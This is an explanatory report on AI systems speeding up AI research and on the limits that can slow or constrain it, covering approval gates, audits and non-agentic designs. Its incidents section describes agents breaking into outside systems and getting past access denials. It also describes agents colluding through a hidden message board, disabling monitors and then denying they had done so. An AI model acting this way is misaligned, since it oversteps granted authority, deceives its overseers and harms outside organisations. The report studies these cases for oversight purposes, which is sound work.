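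In the smooth-scaling scenario, feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years even though R never reaches 1 and the loop never becomes self-amplifying. A rule that kept R below 1 would therefore slow the loop without removing AI's contribution. In the faster scenarios, R eventually falls back below 1 as the paradigm nears its limit, although a new architecture or training method could move that limit and start another period of amplification.

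### Capping closure and adding delay

Burtsev's formulas can be applied, with the same illustrative numbers, to a rule that caps closure, though Burtsev doesn't simulate one. Suppose a company may use an AI-made improvement in its next model only after a person has reviewed it, and reviewers let through at most half of the potential gain. Closure then stays at 0.5 instead of rising.

In the weak-amplification scenario, the gain is 3. At a capability of 0.2, closure without the cap would be 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, and hardening is 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5. The reproduction number would therefore be 0.88 × 3 / 2.5, or about 1.06. With the cap, closure is 0.5 and the reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 / 2.5 = 0.6, so improvements fade instead of building on one another.

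| | Gain of 3 | Gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| R at capability 0 (closure 0.5) | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| R at capability 0.2, no cap (closure 0.88) | 1.06 | 5.28 |
| R at capability 0.2, closure capped at 0.5 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

In the weak scenario, R barely passes 1, and only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. A much looser cap, a little under 0.75, would keep R below 1 throughout.

The same cap has much less effect when the gain is 15. R is 3.75 at the start, where closure is already 0.5, and with the cap in place it stays above 1 until capability reaches about 0.73, well past the AGI threshold. Closure would have to fall below 2/15, or about 0.13, to bring R below 1 at the start. Reviewers would then have to hold back about seven-eighths of what better AI could contribute, which a company seems unlikely to do voluntarily while the improvements looked useful.

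A fixed number of reviewers could have this effect without anyone choosing a strict cap. In the earlier example, the company's staff carefully review 200 changes a week while its agents produce 400. If only reviewed changes could enter the next model, and all were equally valuable, closure could be at most 0.5. If the agents began to produce 1,500 changes a week and staff still reviewed 200, that maximum would fall to about 0.13. In practice, reviewers would start with the most promising changes, so closure would fall more slowly than the share reviewed. The company would also have a growing incentive to review carelessly or let AI do the reviewing.

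Delay works differently. When research is moving very fast, the time an improvement takes to return as better research becomes the main limit on growth. In that case the lead from the earlier derivation grows exponentially at a rate that approaches

ln R / τ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is the delay. For R = 3.75 and a delay of six months, the rate is about 2.6 per year, so the lead doubles roughly every three months. If mandatory testing lengthened the delay to a year, the growth rate would halve and the lead would double roughly every six months.

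At the slow baseline speed where Burtsev's simulations start, however, the same extra six months would reduce the growth rate only from about 0.20 to 0.18 per year, because most of the time goes into making discoveries rather than waiting for them to take effect. A fixed waiting period would therefore slow research most when it was already fast, which is when people would most need the time.

Only lower closure, a smaller gain or greater hardening can bring R below 1; a longer delay cannot. But delay can be the better way to slow a strong loop. In the fast-moving case, doubling the delay slows growth more than halving closure when R is above 4, and less when R is below 4. These comparisons treat one company in isolation. Burtsev also shows that improvements shared among developers can make the group self-amplifying even when no single developer is.

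### Evidence on the present pace

The models show what to measure but don't predict the results, and experts have very different expectations. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation and a rapid acceleration were coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

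Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report that is the source of the company's figures on AI-written code, concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, the assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. The company's index of Gemini's performance, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091 before. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

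The increase from 0.091 to 0.118, about 30%, was not statistically significant. But with only about six months of data, a moderate acceleration could easily fail to reach significance, so the result is better evidence against a dramatic speed-up at Google than against a modest one.

People at Google have also described the situation differently. In the same week as the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was beginning to move onto a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their successors. In November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Brin's remark is compatible with the report, since AI can help with research without making the whole process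 faster. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the report, but it came without comparable measurements.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi notes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress. Results from Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain. The speed-up also surprised informed observers such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected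 only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR saw data that no other outside group has seen, including measurements of training, results for internal models and interviews with staff. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's finding that nothing it observed would prevent further acceleration. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

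Even if METR is right, a doubling in speed does not mean that progress has become self-sustaining. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires computing power to stay constant while AI improves, and Anthropic's did not. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of new chips and staff. Showing that progress is self-sustaining would require evidence that each new unit of capability speeds up research more than the previous one did, and the published part of METR's study does not settle whether this is happening.

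GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and by July 2026 the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead was changing more often, but each new leader improved on the last by less. Stronger competition would produce the same pattern, so the frequent changes are weak evidence for a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones.

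Epoch AI has also found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that the estimate is based on the cost of answering questions from one graduate-level science test since 2023. Cheaper answers let a company run more research agents for the same money. But prices were already falling before agents did much research, so the trend alone does not show how much they contribute to it.

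OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in reply to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its computing power and the alternative is to have no agents at all, a team that gives up 30% of its computing power breaks even when the agents multiply its output by 1/0.7, an increase of about 43%. The same calculation for headcount gives about 67%. The implied benefit is smaller if output rises less than proportionally with either resource, as seems likely. The questions were hypothetical, and researchers who expected to fall back on older agents would have offered less. Even so, the answers suggest a benefit far below the fourfold gains that Anthropic's staff reported.

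Naam points out that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. This does not rule out a speed-up, since agents that need frequent help can still save their users a lot of time.

Overall, the evidence better supports a moderate acceleration at Anthropic, and perhaps at other companies, than either no effect or an already established self-sustaining loop.

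### Computing power and parallel work

How much a limit on autonomy slows the loop also depends on what else is holding research back. Agents can propose and write up thousands of experiments, but each experiment has to run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If agents and experiments are close complements, better agents mostly lengthen the queue for chips. If agents can replace experiments, by choosing them more carefully or predicting their results, a shortage of chips matters less. Attempts to estimate how far agents can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

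Chips are scarce at Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that the company could not fully meet demand for Argon and that its cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to leave computing power for frontier research. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limited how quickly AI could grow. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports the suggestion that such constraints might act as natural guardrails.

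If chips are the bottleneck, human approval may add little delay. Suppose an agent proposes an experiment that must wait three weeks for a place on the company's computers. A reviewer who spends two days on the proposal during that wait delays nothing, and may free the computers for a better experiment by rejecting a bad one. If the company then builds enough data centers to start every experiment immediately, the same review delays each experiment by two days. A limit on autonomy that caused little delay when it was adopted can therefore slow research later, and the pressure to remove it can grow.

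Burtsev treats hardware as a ceiling on the capability a company can deploy. In one set of simulations, ASI requires 100 times the computing power of AGI, and the available computing power grows at a rate of 0.25 per year. If a company has eight times the computing power AGI requires when its software reaches that level, hardware never becomes the constraint. With twice the required amount, hardware delays ASI but not AGI, and with three-quarters it delays both. These numbers are also illustrative. A hardware shortage delays deployment without lowering R, so software could keep improving and produce a rapid advance once the chips arrived.

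It is uncertain whether software would continue to improve. Past algorithmic advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones, so without more computing power many new algorithms might bring little benefit. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more and more chips, and that if chips stopped arriving, the companies or their agents might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

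More capable AI systems also bring in revenue to buy more hardware, which is the slowest part of the feedback cycle that Aguirre describes. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop and the research loop can pass the threshold together when neither would alone. Approval requirements within a research laboratory would leave the economic loop largely intact as long as the company's products kept selling. Legal limits on computing power would restrict that loop more directly.

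Adding more agents also has limits, because some research has to happen in sequence. If choosing the second experiment well depends on the result of a four-week training run, ten thousand agents can't do it any sooner than one. They can run many possible second experiments at once, but that takes more chips and wastes some of the work. Burtsev notes that limits on parallel work and coordination may slow research before the delay in building successors does.

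Some direct evidence suggests that extra agent effort has diminishing returns. METR researchers measured how much agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the fruit within reach goes quickly and further searching yields little. This was one small task with a limited number of improvements to find. If the same pattern held for AI research in general, running more copies of an agent would do little to speed it up, and a company would still depend on people, or on a better agent, for the ideas its current agents could not find.

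## Permissions and human approval

A company that deploys an agent for everyday work must choose, as a research laboratory does, between letting the agent proceed and making it wait. The company can restrict the agent in five ways without changing the model: withholding tools and access, capping spending or working time, requiring approval for certain actions, logging what the agent does, and keeping a way to shut it down from outside.

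### What each limit stops and slows

Access restrictions work regardless of what the agent decides. If the billing agent can read the customer database but can't write to it, it can't delete a record even if it misreads an instruction. The restriction doesn't hinder the agent while the job goes as expected. But if the job needs a second database, the agent stalls until somebody grants access, and managers who tire of such requests may grant broad access in advance.

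A budget caps how much an agent does. An agent with $500 can waste all of it but can't run up a bill for $50,000, and an agent with two hours has to stop even if it has found nothing. Some hard tasks will go unfinished because the agent needed another hour.

An approval gate lets a person refuse a particular action. It stops a harmful action only if the reviewer recognizes the harm, and it slows every action it covers, including harmless ones. It therefore makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database.

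A log of an agent's actions helps people work out what went wrong, but it does not stop any action by itself and barely slows the agent down. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. A person or a program can also monitor the log as the agent works and raise an alarm.

Shutting an agent down from outside can't undo what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, warns that an action may be complete before the automatic monitor flags it. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the billing agent is halfway through moving accounts to a new system, an abrupt halt could leave some customers with two bills.

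Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its rules for the most severe internal alerts after a break-in by its own agents in July 2026. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. About 40 typical Claude Code turns fit in that time. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

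### Luuk's argument for limiting control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that limits of this kind deserve priority over limits on how intelligent AI systems become. The argument starts by splitting an agent's impact into three ingredients. Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test, given what the agent already knows. Knowledge (K) is the stock of established facts that it can reach without new experiments or new permissions. Control (C) is the set of actions that it is both able and allowed to take. With each scored from 0 to 1, impact is

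IKC + KC + C.

The first term covers new discoveries, the second existing know-how, and the third sheer authority, as when a leader of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm.

If all three scores are 0.5, the total is 0.875. Halving control halves the total, to about 0.44, while halving intelligence lowers it only to about 0.81. But this result follows from Luuk's choice of a formula in which the total is zero when control is zero. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and does not claim it is a calibrated law.

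Luuk then sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe or lacks it.
3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together make it competent to cause one.
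6. It misuses that competence quickly.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of reach works against the second condition, slow laboratory experiments against the third, and approval gates against the fourth. The sixth is the problem of alignment, and Luuk assumes the worst about it to see what the other conditions can prevent. The list doesn't cover slower catastrophes or accidents.

An agent might also persuade an employee to hand over control. Luuk proposes dividing authority among several people, so that persuading one of them is not enough.

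### Approval gates in a simulation

To put numbers on the argument, Luuk simulates agents that search for useful discoveries. In the main scenarios, an agent starts with 10 of 100 genuine hypotheses confirmed. The others sit in a pool with 900 useless ones, and the agent can test some of them only after confirming others. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the pool is productive, its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

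β + (1 − β)r.

Suppose that r is 5%. A "superintelligent" agent (β = 0.9) picks a productive hypothesis 90.5% of the time and a "regular" agent (β = 0.1) does so 14.5% of the time, so the superintelligent agent is about six times as fast. This ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine, as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds it, however hard the problem is.

Every test takes one unit of time in digital settings and 100 units in physical ones, regardless of the agent's intelligence. In the gated versions, ten hypotheses that lead to many others require authorization. Testing one of these takes 20 times as long as usual in digital settings and five times as long in physical ones. The table gives the average time an agent needed to make every discovery available to it.

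| Setting | Almost random agent (β = 0.0009) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 814 | 10.5 | 77.2 times |
| Digital, with gates | 927 | 51.5 | 18.0 times |
| Physical, no gates | 80,626 | 979 | 82.4 times |
| Physical, with gates | 79,062 | 1,846 | 42.8 times |

Gates reduce the superintelligent agent's advantage because it wastes so little time on anything else. In the digital setting, they add about 41 units to its search, roughly the wait at two gates. They add 113 units to the random agent's search, but this makes little difference because that agent already needs 814.

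The shrinking ratio is less reassuring than it looks, because the superintelligent agent still finishes the digital search with gates 19 times sooner than the physical search without gates. If a digital test takes one minute, each gate takes 20 minutes and the whole search ends within an hour. Digital work has few natural delays, so the protection depends on how many hours or days the wait lasts, and 20 minutes gives people very little time to notice a problem. Luuk accepts this and recommends putting "physics in the loop" for the most important digital actions, for instance with physical keys, mandatory waiting periods or sign-off by several people.

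The simulation also does not show that limiting control works better than limiting intelligence. Replacing the superintelligent agent with the regular one slows the ungated digital search by a factor of 8.6, compared with 4.9 for adding gates. In the physical setting, the factors are 8.9 and 1.9. Luuk prefers limiting control for practical reasons because, he argues, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improved itself, and if one developer held back, another might not.

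The case for restricting knowledge is also weaker than Luuk suggests. Luuk reports that agents take longer when they start with little knowledge. Yet the superintelligent agent needed 10.5 units when it started with 10% of the genuine hypotheses in the ungated digital setting, and 12 to 13 units when it started with 70% in two other digital scenarios. Those scenarios differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

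Luuk assumes that the gates only delay and never refuse, which understates what a competent reviewer can do, and that they cannot be bypassed, which overstates how secure software can be. Luuk concedes that limits on control would ultimately fail if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligent agent would find. But Luuk argues that a fast bypass requires the agent to find such a flaw, have the means to exploit it and act before anyone responds, and that all of this depends on how people build the particular system.

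### What agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested existing barriers. The most serious began in May, when OpenAI was training an internal research model. Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, and some found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, so they repaired the service and let cybersecurity tests resume. Within days the agents had rebuilt the board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for test answers. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after a security alert.

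A tighter cap on the computing power available to each run might have prevented some of this. The agents responsible used very large amounts of reasoning and rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But the board let agents keep notes and pool computing power across separate runs, so a cap on each run would have restrained the group less than it restrained any one agent.

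The break-in also showed that an approval requirement offers little protection if the agent itself judges whose approval counts. One agent had written that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. However, some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

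OpenAI had run these tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its products. It later found that its production setup for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also found that the monitor it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That second result may look better than it should, because OpenAI had by then tuned at least some of its monitoring to catch this kind of behavior.

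The Australian case involved a much more ordinary task. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when a government portal for Medicare statistics denied it access to some of the information. The agent got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and reported it on September 10, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why.

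OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June, and had often taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. It had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A spending limit on the company's own accounts would not have prevented that payment. Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had refused its request, and an automated grader marked some of its answers correct. Such grading can teach a model to get around refusals.

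In October, OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal monitoring. One agent, told earlier not to send messages on Slack, took the instruction to cover safety notifications and switched off alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then told the user that it had not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company does not know whether its models are overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring.

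An agent might remove its monitor because it misreads an instruction or because it wants to avoid being watched. Access restrictions would help in both cases, since an agent that can't change the monitoring code can't remove the monitor.

The October cases also qualify a finding from METR's earlier catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. No agent in the catalogued incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is a good argument for keeping logs and monitors where agents can't alter them.

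We can't tell from the published cases how often agents behave this way, because OpenAI chose what to publish and most cases arose in training or testing. Anthropic also found that several Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed test environments, starting as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Newer models may behave better. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the agent that removed its monitor in October was an Astra agent.

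Evidence from ordinary customers is thinner. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports from several developers that the model deleted files and databases without their authorization. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of what happened. If the reports are accurate, these deletions are the kind of action an approval gate should catch.

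### Whether people really check

An approval gate that no agent can bypass still depends on the person who operates it. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less of the bias. How a company assigns responsibility for approvals may therefore matter as much as the gate itself.

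Some evidence also supports the worry that reliance on AI erodes reviewers' skills, a problem with automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't use it. On average, using AI did not save them a significant amount of time. The participants were learning something new, so the experiments are weaker evidence about experienced reviewers. But reviewers start as beginners, so a company that hands its beginners' work to agents may find fewer qualified reviewers in a few years.

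Approval by habit is harder to demonstrate than automatic approval. Claude Code users who switch to automatic approval have openly chosen to stop checking each action, but if the billing programmer leaves approval requests on and approves everything without reading, the record looks the same as careful review. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that the programmer had stopped reading, since most requests may deserve approval. A better test would be to plant a few requests that deserve refusal and count how many are approved. Chan and colleagues have proposed a similar exercise for the systems that oversee AI research.

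Some people at the leading companies admit that they no longer follow the details. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet this description without understanding what they approve.

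They also measured how human review has changed in 2,135 open-source code repositories, mostly comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People continued to review about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, the share that people reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%, although it fell only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Per thousand lines of code, reviewers left 36% as many comments on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

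Nearly three times as much code with about 40% as many comments per line means roughly the same number of comments as before. This is only approximate, because the figures come from different groups of contributors, but it fits the idea that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention and now spread it over far more code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since automated checks may already catch the trivial errors that reviewers would otherwise comment on.

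Human review catches errors. In a 2014 study, McIntosh and colleagues found that participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release. This may partly be because better-run projects review more code, but it is what one would expect if reviewers found real faults. People also spotted some of the 2026 incidents early. OpenAI's internal team saw the agents' message board in May, about seven weeks before the company stopped the tests. In a separate case, according to SiliconANGLE, agents began writing to a public wiki on May 24, and a moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting it. The agents responded by putting up backup pages. The moderator had no power to stop the agents, and the internal team's observation did not lead anyone with that power to act in time.

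### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the AI-made work they approve. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The meeting, which might last 90 minutes, resembles a doctoral thesis defense. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer the auditors' questions.

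At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. The auditors expect staff to understand the design, code and process thoroughly, and to be reasonably familiar with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do so reliably. Staff could therefore pass an audit without knowing what tendencies their new model has acquired.

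The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause development of that work, and the release of anything that depends on it, until the staff can show that they understand the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and can have to withdraw earlier releases. The staff can appeal, and managers may not discipline individuals for performing poorly. In Burtsev's terms, the pauses would keep some AI-made gains out of the next model, or at least delay them.

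Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, that chance falls to about 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single change that nobody understood. Auditors could improve their chances by looking first at work that shows signs of hasty review.

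Random audits may also affect work that the auditors never examine. If Mosier's result about accountability carries over, researchers who might have to explain any change will check more changes. Staff could still try to cram before a meeting, so they get short notice, and the auditors look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work.

No company has yet tried the method, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They also expect independent auditors to be hard to find, because few organizations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do often depend on its cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand. If only one company adopted the audits, it might have to pause a release while its competitors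 carried on. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think an external requirement that applies to every company is the strongest protection against companies gradually weakening the audits.

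## Systems built without goals of their own

Approval gates and audits restrain an agent that already pursues goals. Some researchers would rather build non-agentic AI, which would have no preferences about the world. In Thornley's model, a system without such preferences would have no reason to interfere with its off-switch.

### Tools, oracles and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized AI safety researchers for assuming that advanced AI would take the form of an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and argued that a far more capable AI could work the same way, showing people its conclusions and leaving them to act. (Aguirre's "Tool AI" is broader, since it also covers some autonomous systems.)

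Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished between oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue open-ended goals on their own initiative. Bostrom saw safety advantages in oracles but doubted that the categories would stay separate, since a user can ask an oracle how best to get a command carried out. He also warned that a tool that searches hard enough for a solution may find one with harmful effects its users didn't foresee.

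The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many services, such as translating a document or designing a chip, each with a bounded task, budget and running time. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, including AI research, though no single service would need long-term goals.

### How Scientist AI would work

A developer who wants a tool still has to avoid giving it goals by accident during training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design for this, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They attribute dangerous agency to the combination of intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the world to another. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and limit the system's actions to outputting probabilities.

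Suppose that several patients in a drug trial show signs of liver damage. One theory blames the drug, and another blames a virus that is going around the clinic. Part of Scientist AI, the world model, generates theories like these and gives each a weight proportional to

2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the number of bits needed to state the theory. A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses half its weight for every extra bit. If the two theories fit equally well, the drug theory takes one bit more to state and there are no other candidates, the drug theory gets a weight of one-third and the virus theory two-thirds.

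The other part, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over the theories. Someone might ask how likely a higher dose is to injure the next patient. If the chance is 60% under the drug theory and 3% under the virus theory, the answer is

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 3% = 22%.

Common training methods could produce a model that uses only the virus theory, since that theory fits the data just as well. The model would then answer 3%.

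Much of the training data would be text written by people, who make mistakes, lie and have goals. Scientist AI would therefore record "someone wrote X" as the observation and treat the truth of X as an unknown that may help explain why they wrote it. A company's press release calling its drug safe would be evidence of what the company claims, and only indirectly evidence about the drug. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained this way could learn from human writing without imitating human drives such as self-preservation. Each question would also go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions, which would make it harder for the system to carry out a long-term plan.

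Even a pure predictor can influence events. If depositors trust its forecasts, predicting that a bank will fail may start a run, while predicting that it will survive may keep it open. Either forecast could prove accurate, so a system free to choose between them would be deciding whether the bank fails. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

Scientist AI could also guard agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would list plausible interpretations of the safety rules, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and block it if that probability is too high. This might have helped with the OpenAI agent that took an instruction not to send Slack messages as permission to switch off security alerts, because the guard would also have considered the narrower reading.

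Bengio and colleagues plan to build early guards by adapting existing language models, and later to train a full Scientist AI from scratch. They acknowledge that their preferred methods for generating theories have so far been used only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than leading models.

### The argument that training won't produce a dangerous predictor

A predictor could still acquire a goal during training. To prevent this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called consequence invariance. Training may reward a predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose a hospital group uses several versions of a model to forecast admissions and keeps whichever proves most accurate over the next year. A version whose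 forecasts made hospitals behave more predictably might be chosen. The requirement rules out this selection method, although the developers could still add the year's admissions to the data for a later training run.

The central theorem sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then, at every point in training,

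P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guard in place, it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can compute C or R directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

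The theorem does not assume independence, and this calculation is a poor guide to how real networks fail. A single general mistake, such as underestimating the harm that flattery does, could cause thousands of misjudgments at once. Some such mistakes would be honest errors from lack of data, which the argument does not cover. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but a failed search would not confirm the claim.

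The guard can also let risk build up, because it withholds an answer only if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise about 150-fold, turning a 1-in-10,000 chance into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a budget for total risk as one solution. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be wrong when a billing agent is halfway through moving accounts.

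### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in July 2026. LawZero first aims to build a guard that companies could attach to existing models, and it has not decided what its eventual product will be.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. In July, the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources that LawZero intends to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

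The published work is mostly theoretical. The 2026 safety paper sets requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests of the main assumptions to future work.

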